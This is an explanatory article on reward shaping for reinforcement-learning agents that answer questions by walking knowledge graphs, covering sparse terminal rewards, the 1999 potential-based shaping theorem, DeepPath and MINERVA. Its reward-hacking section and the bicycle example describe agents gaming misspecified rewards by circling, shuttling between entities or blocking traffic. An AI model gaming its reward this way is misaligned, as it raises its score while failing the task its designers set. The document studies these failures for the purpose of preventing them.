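# Reward shaping for reinforcement-learning agents that search knowledge graphs

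## Knowledge graphs, search agents and the sparse final reward

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between nodes. Each node is an entity, such as a person, place, film or disease, and each link from one node to another represents one fact about them. Question-answering systems, recommender systems and drug-discovery projects use these graphs. Since 2017, researchers have trained software agents to answer questions by walking through a graph link by link, from the entity named in the question to the entity that should answer it. They use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries many walks, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever received higher rewards. The natural reward comes only at the end of a walk, and only if the walk ends on a listed correct answer. Because this signal is sparse and sometimes misleading, designers add other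 rewards, a practice called reward shaping.

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple: a source entity, a relation and a target entity. Lin, Socher and Xiong (2018), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping*, use a small graph about Barack Obama as an example. The triples (Obama, bornIn, Hawaii) and (Hawaii, locatedIn, US) imply that Obama was born in the US, but no triple in the graph states this. A query is a triple with its target entity missing, such as (Obama, bornIn, ?). An agent that moves from Obama to Hawaii and then to the US has made two hops, and its path also serves as an argument for its answer.

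Such gaps are common. According to Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, more than 66% of the people in Freebase and DBpedia, two large public graphs, have no birthplace on record. Researchers therefore make an open-world assumption, under which a missing triple may be either false or a true fact that nobody entered. The 1-or-0 reward does not account for this distinction, which causes problems later.

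### The walk as a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs a task defined as a decision process, with states, actions, a rule for what follows each action, and a reward. *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017) defined the decision process that most later work uses, for an agent named MINERVA.

The state consists of the agent's current entity and the query, which contains the source entity and the relation. The agent cannot see the answer. Its actions are the outgoing links of the current entity, and choosing a link always moves the agent to the entity at the other end. The designers also add a reversed copy of every triple so that the agent can follow a link backwards and undo a wrong turn.

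Every walk lasts a fixed number of steps T, usually two or three. Some questions need fewer steps, so each entity also has a self-loop, a link back to itself. An agent that reaches its answer early takes the self-loop until the steps run out, so the self-loop works as a "stop" action. After step T, the environment gives a terminal reward of 1 if the agent is at a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The agent's policy, which gives the probability of each possible next step, is a neural network. It takes the query relation, the current entity and a running memory of the path as input, and scores every available link. The memory matters because the current entity alone is rarely enough to choose the next move. In *M-Walk*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent at the entity "Hawaii". Moving to the US is right if the agent came from Obama with a question about citizenship,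 but the name "Hawaii" contains neither piece of information. When Das and colleagues removed the memory on a graph of family relations, the share of queries with the right answer in first place fell by 27 percentage points.

To make a training query, the designer takes a known triple from the graph, hides its target and asks the agent to find it. The designer must also remove the direct link, or the agent would follow it to the answer. In *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Burns and colleagues (2024) delete this link before they work out which other routes lead to the answer. When a query has several listed answers, Das and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, split it into queries with one answer each. At the last step, both groups block the listed answers other than the current target.

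### Learning from one number

Most of these agents learn by REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. The agent samples a walk from its current policy and collects the reward. For each step of the walk, the algorithm then works out which change in the network's weights would make that step more probable, multiplies the change by the reward, and applies it:

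$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \;\approx\; R(s_T)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected reward, π(a | s) for the probability of taking link a in state s, and R(s_T) for the terminal reward. Because the reward multiplies the whole sum, a walk that receives 0 leaves the weights unchanged, while a walk that receives 1 has every step reinforced with the same factor, whether the step was the key inference, a detour or an accident.

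Das and colleagues soften this by subtracting a moving average of past rewards, which makes a failed walk slightly less probable. They also add a bonus for keeping the policy varied. Even so, as Ma and colleagues point out, an agent that has found one rewarded path to an answer gets no more reward for finding a second, better one.

The agent has to reach an answer by luck before any of this can start. Suppose each entity has 20 outgoing links and the agent makes 3 hops, so there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible walks. If only one ends on the answer, an untrained agent that picks links at random will need 8,000 attempts on average to see its first reward. Das and colleagues sample 20 walks each time a training query comes up, so in this example the agent would have about a 1 in 400 chance each time of learning anything from the query.

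Twenty is a realistic number of choices, close to the average for FB15k-237, a standard test graph. Reversed links roughly double that number, and some entities, such as the US, have thousands of neighbours, which makes the search harder. However, several walks usually reach the answer, and what the network learns from one query carries over to others. Ma and colleagues report that 99.8% of FB15k-237 queries have a correct answer within three hops, so the difficulty lies in picking the right short path among thousands.

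Shen and colleagues measured how much a sparse reward hurts learning on a puzzle with three unmarked milk containers, which an agent must fill, empty and pour until one of them holds a given volume. The reward was again 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Their best REINFORCE agent solved 49% of the puzzles, while M-Walk, which looks ahead by simulating many walks and then learns from them, solved 99%. Both agents had the same reward, so much of REINFORCE's failure must come from how rarely plain sampling reaches a solution. *DeepPath* (2017), published in the same year as MINERVA, reported very poor convergence from trial and error alone, so it began with supervised training.

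The bare terminal reward is still in use. *Theseus in the Graph* (2026) uses Lin and colleagues' agent but rewards it with only 1 or 0. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Pretraining for Efficient Target-Oriented Path Exploration in Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, use the same reward on graphs whose facts carry dates, and note that most sampled walks still earn no reward. The problem takes another form in language-model agents. GRPO, a common method for training them, has the model attempt each question several times and learn from the differences in reward within the group. If every attempt is wrong, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that group, as *Call Neighbours Yourself* (2026) explains.

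### Right answers without pay, and pay without reasons

Sparse rewards slow learning. The terminal reward has two other faults that can make the agent learn the wrong thing, however long it trains.

A false negative is a true answer that earns no reward because its triple is missing from the graph. For example, if the graph lists only Hawaii for the query (Obama, bornIn, ?), a walk that ends at the US earns 0 even though the US is a true answer. A nonsensical answer such as John McCain earns the same reward. Because the probabilities of all available steps must add up to one, each rewarded walk also makes the agent less likely to reach the unlisted true answer.

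A spurious path reaches a correct answer by coincidence and gives no reason to believe it. In Lin and colleagues' example graph, an (invented) endorsement links Obama to McCain. An agent asked where Obama was born can follow that link, go from McCain to the US, where he lives, and then follow a locatedIn link backwards to Hawaii. The answer is correct, so the agent receives the full reward of 1, even though the endorsement has no bearing on Obama's birthplace and the last step could just as well have ended in any other state. REINFORCE then makes all three steps more likely, and the agent may wrongly answer Hawaii for another politician endorsed by McCain.

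Lin and colleagues argue that spurious paths usually outnumber sound ones, so the agent tends to find a spurious one first. It then samples that path more often, gets more reward from it, and explores less. Entities with very many links make this worse. Studies from 2021 to 2023 measured how common the problem is by checking whether rewarded paths made sense.

### Embedding models

Embedding models are an older way to fill gaps in a graph than walking it, and several reward designs borrow from them. An embedding model represents each entity and each relation as a vector of perhaps 200 numbers, and uses the three vectors for a triple to score how likely it is to be true. To answer a query, the model scores every entity in the graph as a possible target and ranks them.

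The models use different scoring formulas. TransE treats a relation as a shift, so the source vector plus the relation vector should land near the target vector. DistMult multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Swapping the source and target does not change this score, so DistMult cannot distinguish (Hawaii, locatedIn, US) from (US, locatedIn, Hawaii). ComplEx fixes this by using complex numbers. ConvE, by Dettmers and colleagues, arranges the source and relation vectors in a grid, applies filters like those used in image recognition, and compares the result with the target vector.

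ConvE's training pushes the scores of listed triples towards 1 and those of unlisted triples towards 0, so it also treats true triples missing from the graph as false. The model can still give these triples fairly high scores, because entities with similar links end up with similar vectors. Embedding models had the best overall results on four of five graphs in Lin and colleagues' comparison, but they do not provide a path that a person could check.

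### Measuring accuracy

For a fair comparison, the walking agent must also produce a ranked list of answers, which it does by beam search. At each hop it keeps and extends only a fixed number of the most probable partial walks (Das and colleagues keep 50). At the end it ranks the entities it has reached by the probability of the walk that led there, so an entity that no surviving walk reached cannot appear in the list. M-Walk uses a different search but has the same limit, with about 20 to 60 candidates per query on the graph WN18RR. It ranked the right answer first about 80% of the time when that answer was among the candidates, and most of its errors occurred when it was not.

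Two measures then turn ranks into a score. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average over all test queries of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank. Many papers multiply it by 100, so 0.51 appears as 51. Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer ranks in the top k. The choice of measure can change which system looks better. Moon, Kang and Ko (2026) give an example with three queries in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*. Model A ranks the correct answers 1st, 2nd and 50th, and model B ranks them 2nd, 2nd and 5th. A has the higher MRR (0.51 against 0.40), but B has the higher Hits@5 (100% against 67%). Neither measure depends on the path, so a spurious walk to the right entity scores as well as a sound one.

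Evaluators normally remove the other known correct answers from the list before reading off a rank, so that a system does not lose points for ranking one of them first. They can remove only the answers they can see. Lin and colleagues tuned their agent on a development set while the test facts stayed hidden, and it reached an MRR of 73.0 on the medical graph UMLS. When they scored the same agent against the complete graph, its MRR was 95.1. The 22-point gap came entirely from true answers that the first evaluation had marked as errors. On NELL-995, the score was 78.8 in both evaluations. This difference between the graphs is consistent with their queries, since 99% of the UMLS development queries involve relations that typically have more than one answer, compared with 13% on NELL-995.

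### The five usual test graphs

Most experiments on graph-walking agents use the same five graphs. The sizes below are from Lin and colleagues, and the numbers of test queries are from Das and colleagues.

| Graph | Content | Entities | Relations | Facts | Links per entity, mean (median) | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | Biomedical concepts | 135 | 46 | 5,216 | 38.6 (28) | 661 |
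| Kinship | Family relations among the Alyawarra of Central Australia | 104 | 25 | 8,544 | 82.2 (82) | 1,074 |
| FB15k-237 | Films, actors, awards and sports, from Freebase | 14,505 | 237 | 272,115 | 19.7 (14) | 20,466 |
| WN18RR | Relations between word meanings, from WordNet | 40,945 | 11 | 86,835 | 2.2 (2) | 3,134 |
| NELL-995 | General facts, many about athletes, teams and companies | 75,492 | 200 | 154,213 | 4.1 (1) | 2,818 |

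(For Kinship, Lin and colleagues print a mean of 85.15 links. Their own counts give 82.15, which is also the figure in Das and colleagues.)

FB15k-237 and WN18RR are repaired versions of older graphs. In the originals, many test facts were training facts reversed. For example, the training set might state that A is a broader term than B, and a test question would be to name a narrower term than A. Dettmers and colleagues showed that a simple rule for reversing facts matched the best models of the time on both originals, and they advised against further use of either one.

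The main problem with the final reward depends on how densely the graph is linked. About 6,700 two-hop walks start from a typical Kinship entity, but they end on only 104 entities, so around 65 walks lead to any given answer. An agent can therefore earn rewards easily, but those walks are unlikely to all be good reasons for the answer. On WN18RR, the same rough calculation gives about ten three-hop walks. An agent can soon try them all, but it may well find that none reaches the answer and so earn no reward.

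Results on the two small graphs are also unsteady. Shan and Luo (2026), in *Recipe-Controlled Decoder Audit for Structural Knowledge-Graph Completion*, trained ComplEx and DistMult under matched conditions. ComplEx had the higher MRR on UMLS, 0.943 to 0.921, but in an earlier batch of runs with a somewhat different set-up, DistMult led by 0.871 to 0.834. A lead of two or three points on UMLS is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another.

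## 1999: when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Sparse rewards held back reinforcement learning long before anyone trained an agent on a knowledge graph. An obvious remedy is to give the agent a small reward for each step of progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this with an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away.

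In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of states with the goal at one end. Every move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1. A round trip then earns 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, a round trip earns −2, as it did before the bonus.

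### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then pays the following bonus on top of the original reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

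The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 1, the bonus is the change in potential.

Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the potential or the environment. They also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by the same positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer would have to know how that environment works to be sure.

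The proof adds up the bonuses along a walk s₀, s₁, …, s_T, each with its discount:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the start and the end appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same power of γ, so they cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum.

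When the discounted bonuses are summed, only the terms for the first and last states remain. The agent does not choose where it starts, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The last state's term shrinks to zero as T grows if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. The bonuses then change every policy's expected return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

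The theorem only concerns the total bonus over a loop. Single moves within the loop can still earn positive bonuses, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

Klassen also gives the proof for single actions. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in the state, the best action doesn't change.

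The same identity suggests setting Φ(s) to the highest return that the agent can expect from s. The best action in every state would then have a shaped value of exactly 0 and every worse action a negative one, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. Designers do not know these returns in advance, so they approximate them. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a square grid on which every move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected return.

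### Walks that end after a fixed number of steps

A walk on a knowledge graph ends, usually after two or three hops, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the sum. Because this term depends on where the agent finishes, it can change which policy is best.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, either of which ends the episode. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts next to both, in a state with a potential of 0. With the bonus, the first goal yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ. The agent will prefer the first goal, which has no reward of its own, for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1), and designers nearly always choose a much higher γ.

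Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a walk stops, even if it stops only because the steps have run out. The same entity keeps its usual potential when another walk passes through it. With a final potential of zero, the added reward for the last move is −Φ(s_{T−1}), which cancels whatever the agent has gained from rising potentials. For walks of equal length, any other constant would also work, as long as it is the same for every possible final state.

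The 1999 theorem did not reveal this problem. According to Klassen, its version for γ = 1 assumes that every policy eventually reaches the same final state, so all walks end with the same potential. But a walk on the knowledge graph FB15k-237 could end at any of more than 14,000 entities.

### An example with three entities

The smallest graph that shows what can go wrong has three entities in a line: a person, their city of birth, and the country that contains the city. The agent must find the person's country of birth. It starts at the person, makes T = 5 moves, and earns a terminal reward of 1 if it ends at the country. On each move, it can follow a link in either direction or take a self-loop to stay where it is.

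Suppose the designer reasons that the city is a useful stepping stone and pays a bonus b each time the agent enters it from another entity. Three walks matter:

- **Direct:** person → city → country, then three self-loops.
- **Detour:** person → city → person → city → country, then one self-loop.
- **Shuttle:** person → city → person → city → person → city.

The potential-based alternative sets Φ(city) = b and gives the other two entities a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the total rewards are:

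| Walk | Terminal reward alone | With bonus b on each entry | With potential, not reset at the end | With potential, zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 + b | 1 | 1 |
| Detour | 1 | 1 + 2b | 1 | 1 |
| Shuttle | 0 | 3b | b | 0 |

With the simple bonus, the detour earns more than the direct walk for any b above 0. When b is above 1, the shuttle earns the most, so the best policy is never to answer the question.

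With the potential, the agent gains b when it enters the city and loses b when it leaves, so the detour earns no more than the direct walk. The shuttle ends in the city, where the agent would keep its last b if the potential still applied at the end. If b is above 1, that would still be more than the reward for a correct answer. Setting the final potential to zero removes this extra reward and makes the totals the same as with the terminal reward alone.

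### What the guarantee costs

The first and last columns of the table are identical, so the bonus leaves the totals unchanged and can help only by changing how the agent learns.

For agents trained with REINFORCE, even this effect is small. A common version of the algorithm weights each step of a walk by the rewards that come after it, because a choice cannot affect earlier rewards. Let G_t be the sum of the original rewards from step t onwards. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the bonuses from step t onwards add up to −Φ(s_t), so the shaped sum is:

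$$\tilde G_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

An amount subtracted in this way is called a baseline if it does not depend on which action the agent takes. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions in a state always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\Phi(s) = \Phi(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = \Phi(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies this argument to learning rewards from demonstrations. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023), Gupta, Chandak and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

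Whether the noise falls or rises depends on the potential. Suppose an agent at the city reaches the answer half the time. If the city's potential is 0.5, a success has a weight of 0.5 and a failure −0.5, so the agent learns something from both. If the potential is 100, the weights are −99 and −100. The average update is the same, but each update is about 200 times as large and is almost entirely noise.

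If REINFORCE instead weights every step of a walk by the walk's total reward, as in the previous section's formula, the bonuses add up to the constant −Φ(s₀). They then act only as a single baseline for each query, much like the moving average that Das and colleagues subtract.

A potential-based bonus also cannot make a sound path to a correct answer earn more in total than a spurious one. In the Obama example, every walk to Hawaii earns 1 − Φ(Obama), including the spurious walk through John McCain. Giving McCain a very low potential does not change this, because the agent recovers on leaving McCain whatever it lost on arriving. Letting the potential depend on the whole path so far does not help either, because the sum still telescopes. All walks to a listed answer receive the same terminal reward, and by the theorem they remain tied after shaping. To favour sound paths, or to reward unlisted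 answers as Lin and colleagues did in 2018, a designer has to change which policies are optimal and so give up the guarantee.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes another drawback of setting the final potential to zero. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, all finite walks that miss it have the same return, so a walk that stops one hop short of the answer gets no more total reward than one that went the wrong way from the start. The paper's method keeps non-zero potentials at the end.

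### How much a potential helps in practice

Many agents learn with the help of a critic, a second network that estimates the return from each state. A potential can make more difference to these agents because it gives the critic information it has not yet learned. For Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, both Gupta and colleagues and a later study cite a 2003 proof that shaping has the same effect as starting the estimates at Φ instead of zero. A good potential therefore gives the agent better initial estimates, but if the potential is bad, the agent has to correct them during training.

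The later study, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026), trained agents with a critic to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line of wall or lava with a single opening. Each agent saw only a small square of the grid around itself. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest open path. A third reward gave a bonus for any reduction in the straight-line distance but no penalty for moving away, as in the bicycle experiment. The figures below are success rates averaged over all of training, from ten runs each.

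| Reward in training | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| One-sided bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned the task, and almost all of their final test episodes contained a loop. Moving back and forth between two cells yielded up to about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, while reaching the goal yielded less than 1.

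The shortest-path potential helped clearly on the lava grids, where agents without it often failed to find the opening. It did not help on the wall grids. With the smaller view, three of its ten runs never learned, for reasons Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not explain. The average drop could be due to chance (p = 0.22), but the smaller drop with the straight-line potential was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

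The zero final potential also gave the agent an immediate bonus for stepping into lava, because this ended the episode and raised the potential from a negative value to zero. Halfway to the goal, the bonus was about 0.5 with the straight-line potential, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. The totals even out over a whole episode, but an untrained agent has not learned this yet. With the larger view, early deaths in lava rose from 22.5% of episodes to 53.3%. This problem does not arise for a graph-walking agent with a fixed number of hops, because it cannot end its walk early.

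The shortest-path potential required a full map of the grid. On a knowledge graph, a designer could similarly count the hops from each entity to the listed answer of a training query. This might help an agent with a critic find answers sooner, but it would favor a short spurious route as much as a short sound one.

### Reward misspecification and reward hacking

The circling bicycle is a case of reward misspecification, a mismatch between what the reward encourages and what the designer wants. Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits such a mismatch to raise the reward without achieving the designer's goal. Researchers usually call the training reward the proxy and the designer's goal the true reward.

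Formal definitions of a misspecified reward differ in breadth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a proxy misspecified whenever it does not preserve the true reward's order of preference. Gupta and colleagues call an added reward misspecified if a policy that is optimal with it may not be optimal without it. On the three-entity graph, take the terminal reward as the true reward and set the simple bonus to b = 0.6. The shuttle then earns 1.8 and the direct walk 1.6, which reverses their true order, so the bonus is misspecified by the survey's definition. It is not misspecified by Gupta and colleagues' definition, because the detour earns the most (2.2) and still ends on the answer.

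Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of hacking. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the two rooms more. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner values more.

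This case is safe only if the robot makes a definite choice of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that once policies can act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. In the three-entity graph, even with a bonus of only 0.1, an agent that takes the detour nine times out of ten and the shuttle otherwise earns 1.11 on average. The direct walk earns 1.10, so the proxy ranks it lower, although it always answers and the mixed policy fails a tenth of the time. Potential-based shaping meets the first condition because it changes every policy's return by the same constant.

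Few practical rewards meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable reward, which they concede is arguably too strict. A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related criticism that we cannot judge from hackability whether the trained policy is good or bad.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparing the trained agent with a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters, which rules out rewards that were never sensible. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on total commuting time. The trained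 cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved faster while other cars waited on the ramps. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380 under the trained one.

For the three-entity graph, the base policy could be an agent that picks among its available links at random. It ends at the country in 27% of walks. With b = 1.5, the proxy is still positively correlated with the terminal reward under this policy, but the best-scoring walk is the shuttle, in which the agent never answers. Learning the shuttle is therefore reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. With b = 0.6, the best-scoring walk is the detour, in which the agent always answers, so learning the detour does not count as reward hacking under that definition.

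A common warning sign during training is that the proxy return rises while the true return falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that this sign misses exploits that are present from the beginning or that raise the proxy without affecting the quality of the work. The detour is of the second kind, since it adds b to the agent's score without changing the answer.

These definitions all depend on what counts as the true reward. The calculations above used the terminal reward, but a designer who wants the agent to reason soundly has to treat that reward as a proxy too, because it gives full credit to spurious paths that reach the right answer. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) used potential-based shaping in an experiment with a deliberately flawed reward, so that the shaping would not introduce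 a second flaw. On a knowledge graph, potential-based shaping would likewise add no new mismatch between the reward and the designer's goal, but spurious paths would still earn full credit.

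## 2017: the first search agents and their two reward designs

In 2017, two teams trained agents to search knowledge graphs and chose opposite reward designs. *DeepPath*, by Xiong, Hoang and Wang, rewards its agent for three properties the designers wanted in a path. MINERVA, the agent of Das and colleagues, receives only the 1-or-0 reward for its final entity. Neither team used potential-based shaping. DeepPath's rewards are designed to favour some routes to the answer over others, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

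### DeepPath's three rewards

DeepPath's agent has an easier task than MINERVA's because it is given the answer. It receives two entities that stand in some relation, such as an athlete and a team, and looks for other paths between them. DeepPath trains a separate agent for each relation and uses the paths that agent finds as rules for judging whether the relation holds between new pairs.

The agent's state consists of two vectors from the embedding model TransE: the current entity's vector, and the target's vector minus the current entity's. Since TransE represents relations as shifts between entity vectors, the difference approximates the shift still needed to reach the target.

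When a walk reaches the target, the agent receives a weighted sum of three rewards:

$$R = \lambda_1 r_{\text{global}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{efficiency}} + \lambda_3 r_{\text{diversity}}$$

$$r_{\text{global}} = \begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the path reaches the target}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{1}{\text{length}(p)} \qquad r_{\text{diversity}} = -\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i=1}^{|F|}\cos(\mathbf p,\mathbf p_i)$$

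Here length(p) is the number of hops in the path p, F is the set of paths already found, and the λs are weights the designers choose.

The efficiency reward favors short paths because they are thought to be more reliable evidence than long ones. They also make the search faster. The diversity reward is smaller for a path that resembles earlier ones. It is meant to discourage similar paths, which the agent tends to find because entity pairs with the same relation have similar vectors. Such paths may only repeat the same evidence.

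In the published pseudocode, the agent receives the weighted sum only after a success, when the global reward is always +1, so the formula's −1 never enters the sum. The agent does receive −1 when it chooses a relation that the current entity does not have. It then stays at that entity and tries again.

The diversity reward has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. A path's vector **p** is the sum of its relations' vectors. If TransE fitted the graph perfectly, each relation's vector would equal the difference between the vectors of the entities it connects. The sum would then telescope, like the bonuses in the 1999 proof, so every path from the source to the target would have the same vector. Any two of these paths would have a cosine similarity of 1, even if they shared no relations. TransE's fit is only approximate, so the similarities vary in practice, but for two paths between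 the same entities the variation comes entirely from the model's errors.

### The warm start

DeepPath reports that an agent trained by trial and error alone found no useful path, even after long training. At each step, the agent has to choose from all the relations in the graph, including those the current entity doesn't have. NELL-995 has 200 relations, or 400 with their reversed copies, so there are 400¹⁰ (about 10²⁶) possible sequences of ten choices, and nearly all are invalid.

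The designers therefore began with supervised training, as AlphaGo's makers had done with expert Go moves. They found example paths by breadth-first search, which looks at everything one hop away, then everything two hops away, and so on. They ran it from both ends until the two searches met. The agent received +1 for every step of an example path, which amounts to training it to imitate the path. Training with the three rewards began only after this stage.

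Breadth-first search finds the shortest paths first, so an agent that imitated them would have trouble finding longer ones. To counter this, the designers picked a random intermediate entity, searched for a path from the source to that entity and another from there to the target, and joined the two. They wanted the rewards alone to determine which paths the agent preferred. However, a route through a random entity is longer but no more relevant to the relation. Das and colleagues also consider shortest paths poor examples to imitate, because the right path depends on the question.

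Later experiments tested how much the warm start matters. Ma and colleagues replaced DeepPath's example paths with labels that cover all the correct paths from each entity, and kept the rest of its training. On NELL-995, the agent's success rate rose from 5.7% to 12.7%. Its mean average precision (MAP), which is 1 if every true answer ranks above every false one, rose from 0.663 to 0.730. (The original paper reported 0.796, so only the comparison within the rerun is informative.)

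MINERVA can learn without a warm start, but Ma and colleagues found that it too benefits from one. Its Hits@1 rose from 65.3% to 71.4% on NELL-995, and by a point or less on WN18RR and FB15K-237. On three graphs with dated facts, a warm start raised the MRR of Liu and Chen's agent by less than half a point, although the agent learned faster. With ten epochs (passes through the training data) of warm start and 50 of reinforcement learning, it reached an average reward that took more than 100 epochs to reach without a warm start. For agents that choose only among existing links, then, a warm start mainly saves training time, except on NELL-995.

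### How the length reward can favour a coincidence

One of DeepPath's relations is filmCountry, which links a film to its country of origin. The agent found paths for it, including a single hop along filmReleaseRegion and a two-hop path from the film to a filming location and then to that location's country.

For example, a hypothetical French film might be shot in Marseille and released in 20 countries, including France. The release path reaches France, but the same relation also leads to 19 wrong countries, so reaching France this way is largely a coincidence. The location path is better evidence for the answer, though it isn't conclusive, since foreign crews also film in Marseille.

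Suppose all three weights are 1 and the agent has not yet found any paths, so that the diversity reward is zero:

| Path | Global | Efficiency | Total in DeepPath | Reward in MINERVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film → France (release region) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Film → Marseille → France (location) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The agent gets a third more reward for the weaker evidence. It is also likely to find this evidence sooner, because it needs only one right choice instead of two.

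Once the agent has found the release path, the diversity reward could reverse this order. Repeating the release path now earns 2 − λ₃, because its similarity to itself is 1. Taking the location path, whose similarity to the release path is c, earns 1.5 − cλ₃, which is higher only if λ₃(1 − c) is above 0.5. With c = 0.2, λ₃ has to exceed 0.625. With c = 0.9, which is plausible given how TransE adds up relations, it has to exceed 5.

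A later stage of DeepPath can limit the damage. A regression model uses the discovered paths as yes-or-no features and learns a weight for each from true and false entity pairs. If the release path also connects films to the wrong countries, the model can give it little weight, provided the agent has found a better path.

### MINERVA and the entropy bonus

MINERVA chooses only among its current entity's links and makes at most three moves. An average NELL-995 entity has about four links, counting reversed ones, so MINERVA has roughly 4³, or 64, possible walks, compared with DeepPath's 10²⁶ sequences. This smaller search space probably explains why MINERVA could learn from scratch. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) still describes both agents' rewards as extremely sparse.

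Besides its 20 walks per query and its moving-average baseline, MINERVA has a bonus for keeping the policy varied, a technique called entropy regularisation. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

If 20 links are equally probable, the entropy is ln 20, or about 3.0. It falls to about 0.09 if one link has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest. The designers multiply the entropy by a constant β and add it to the objective. For FB15K-237 they set β to 0.02, so a choice among 20 links can add at most 0.06, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

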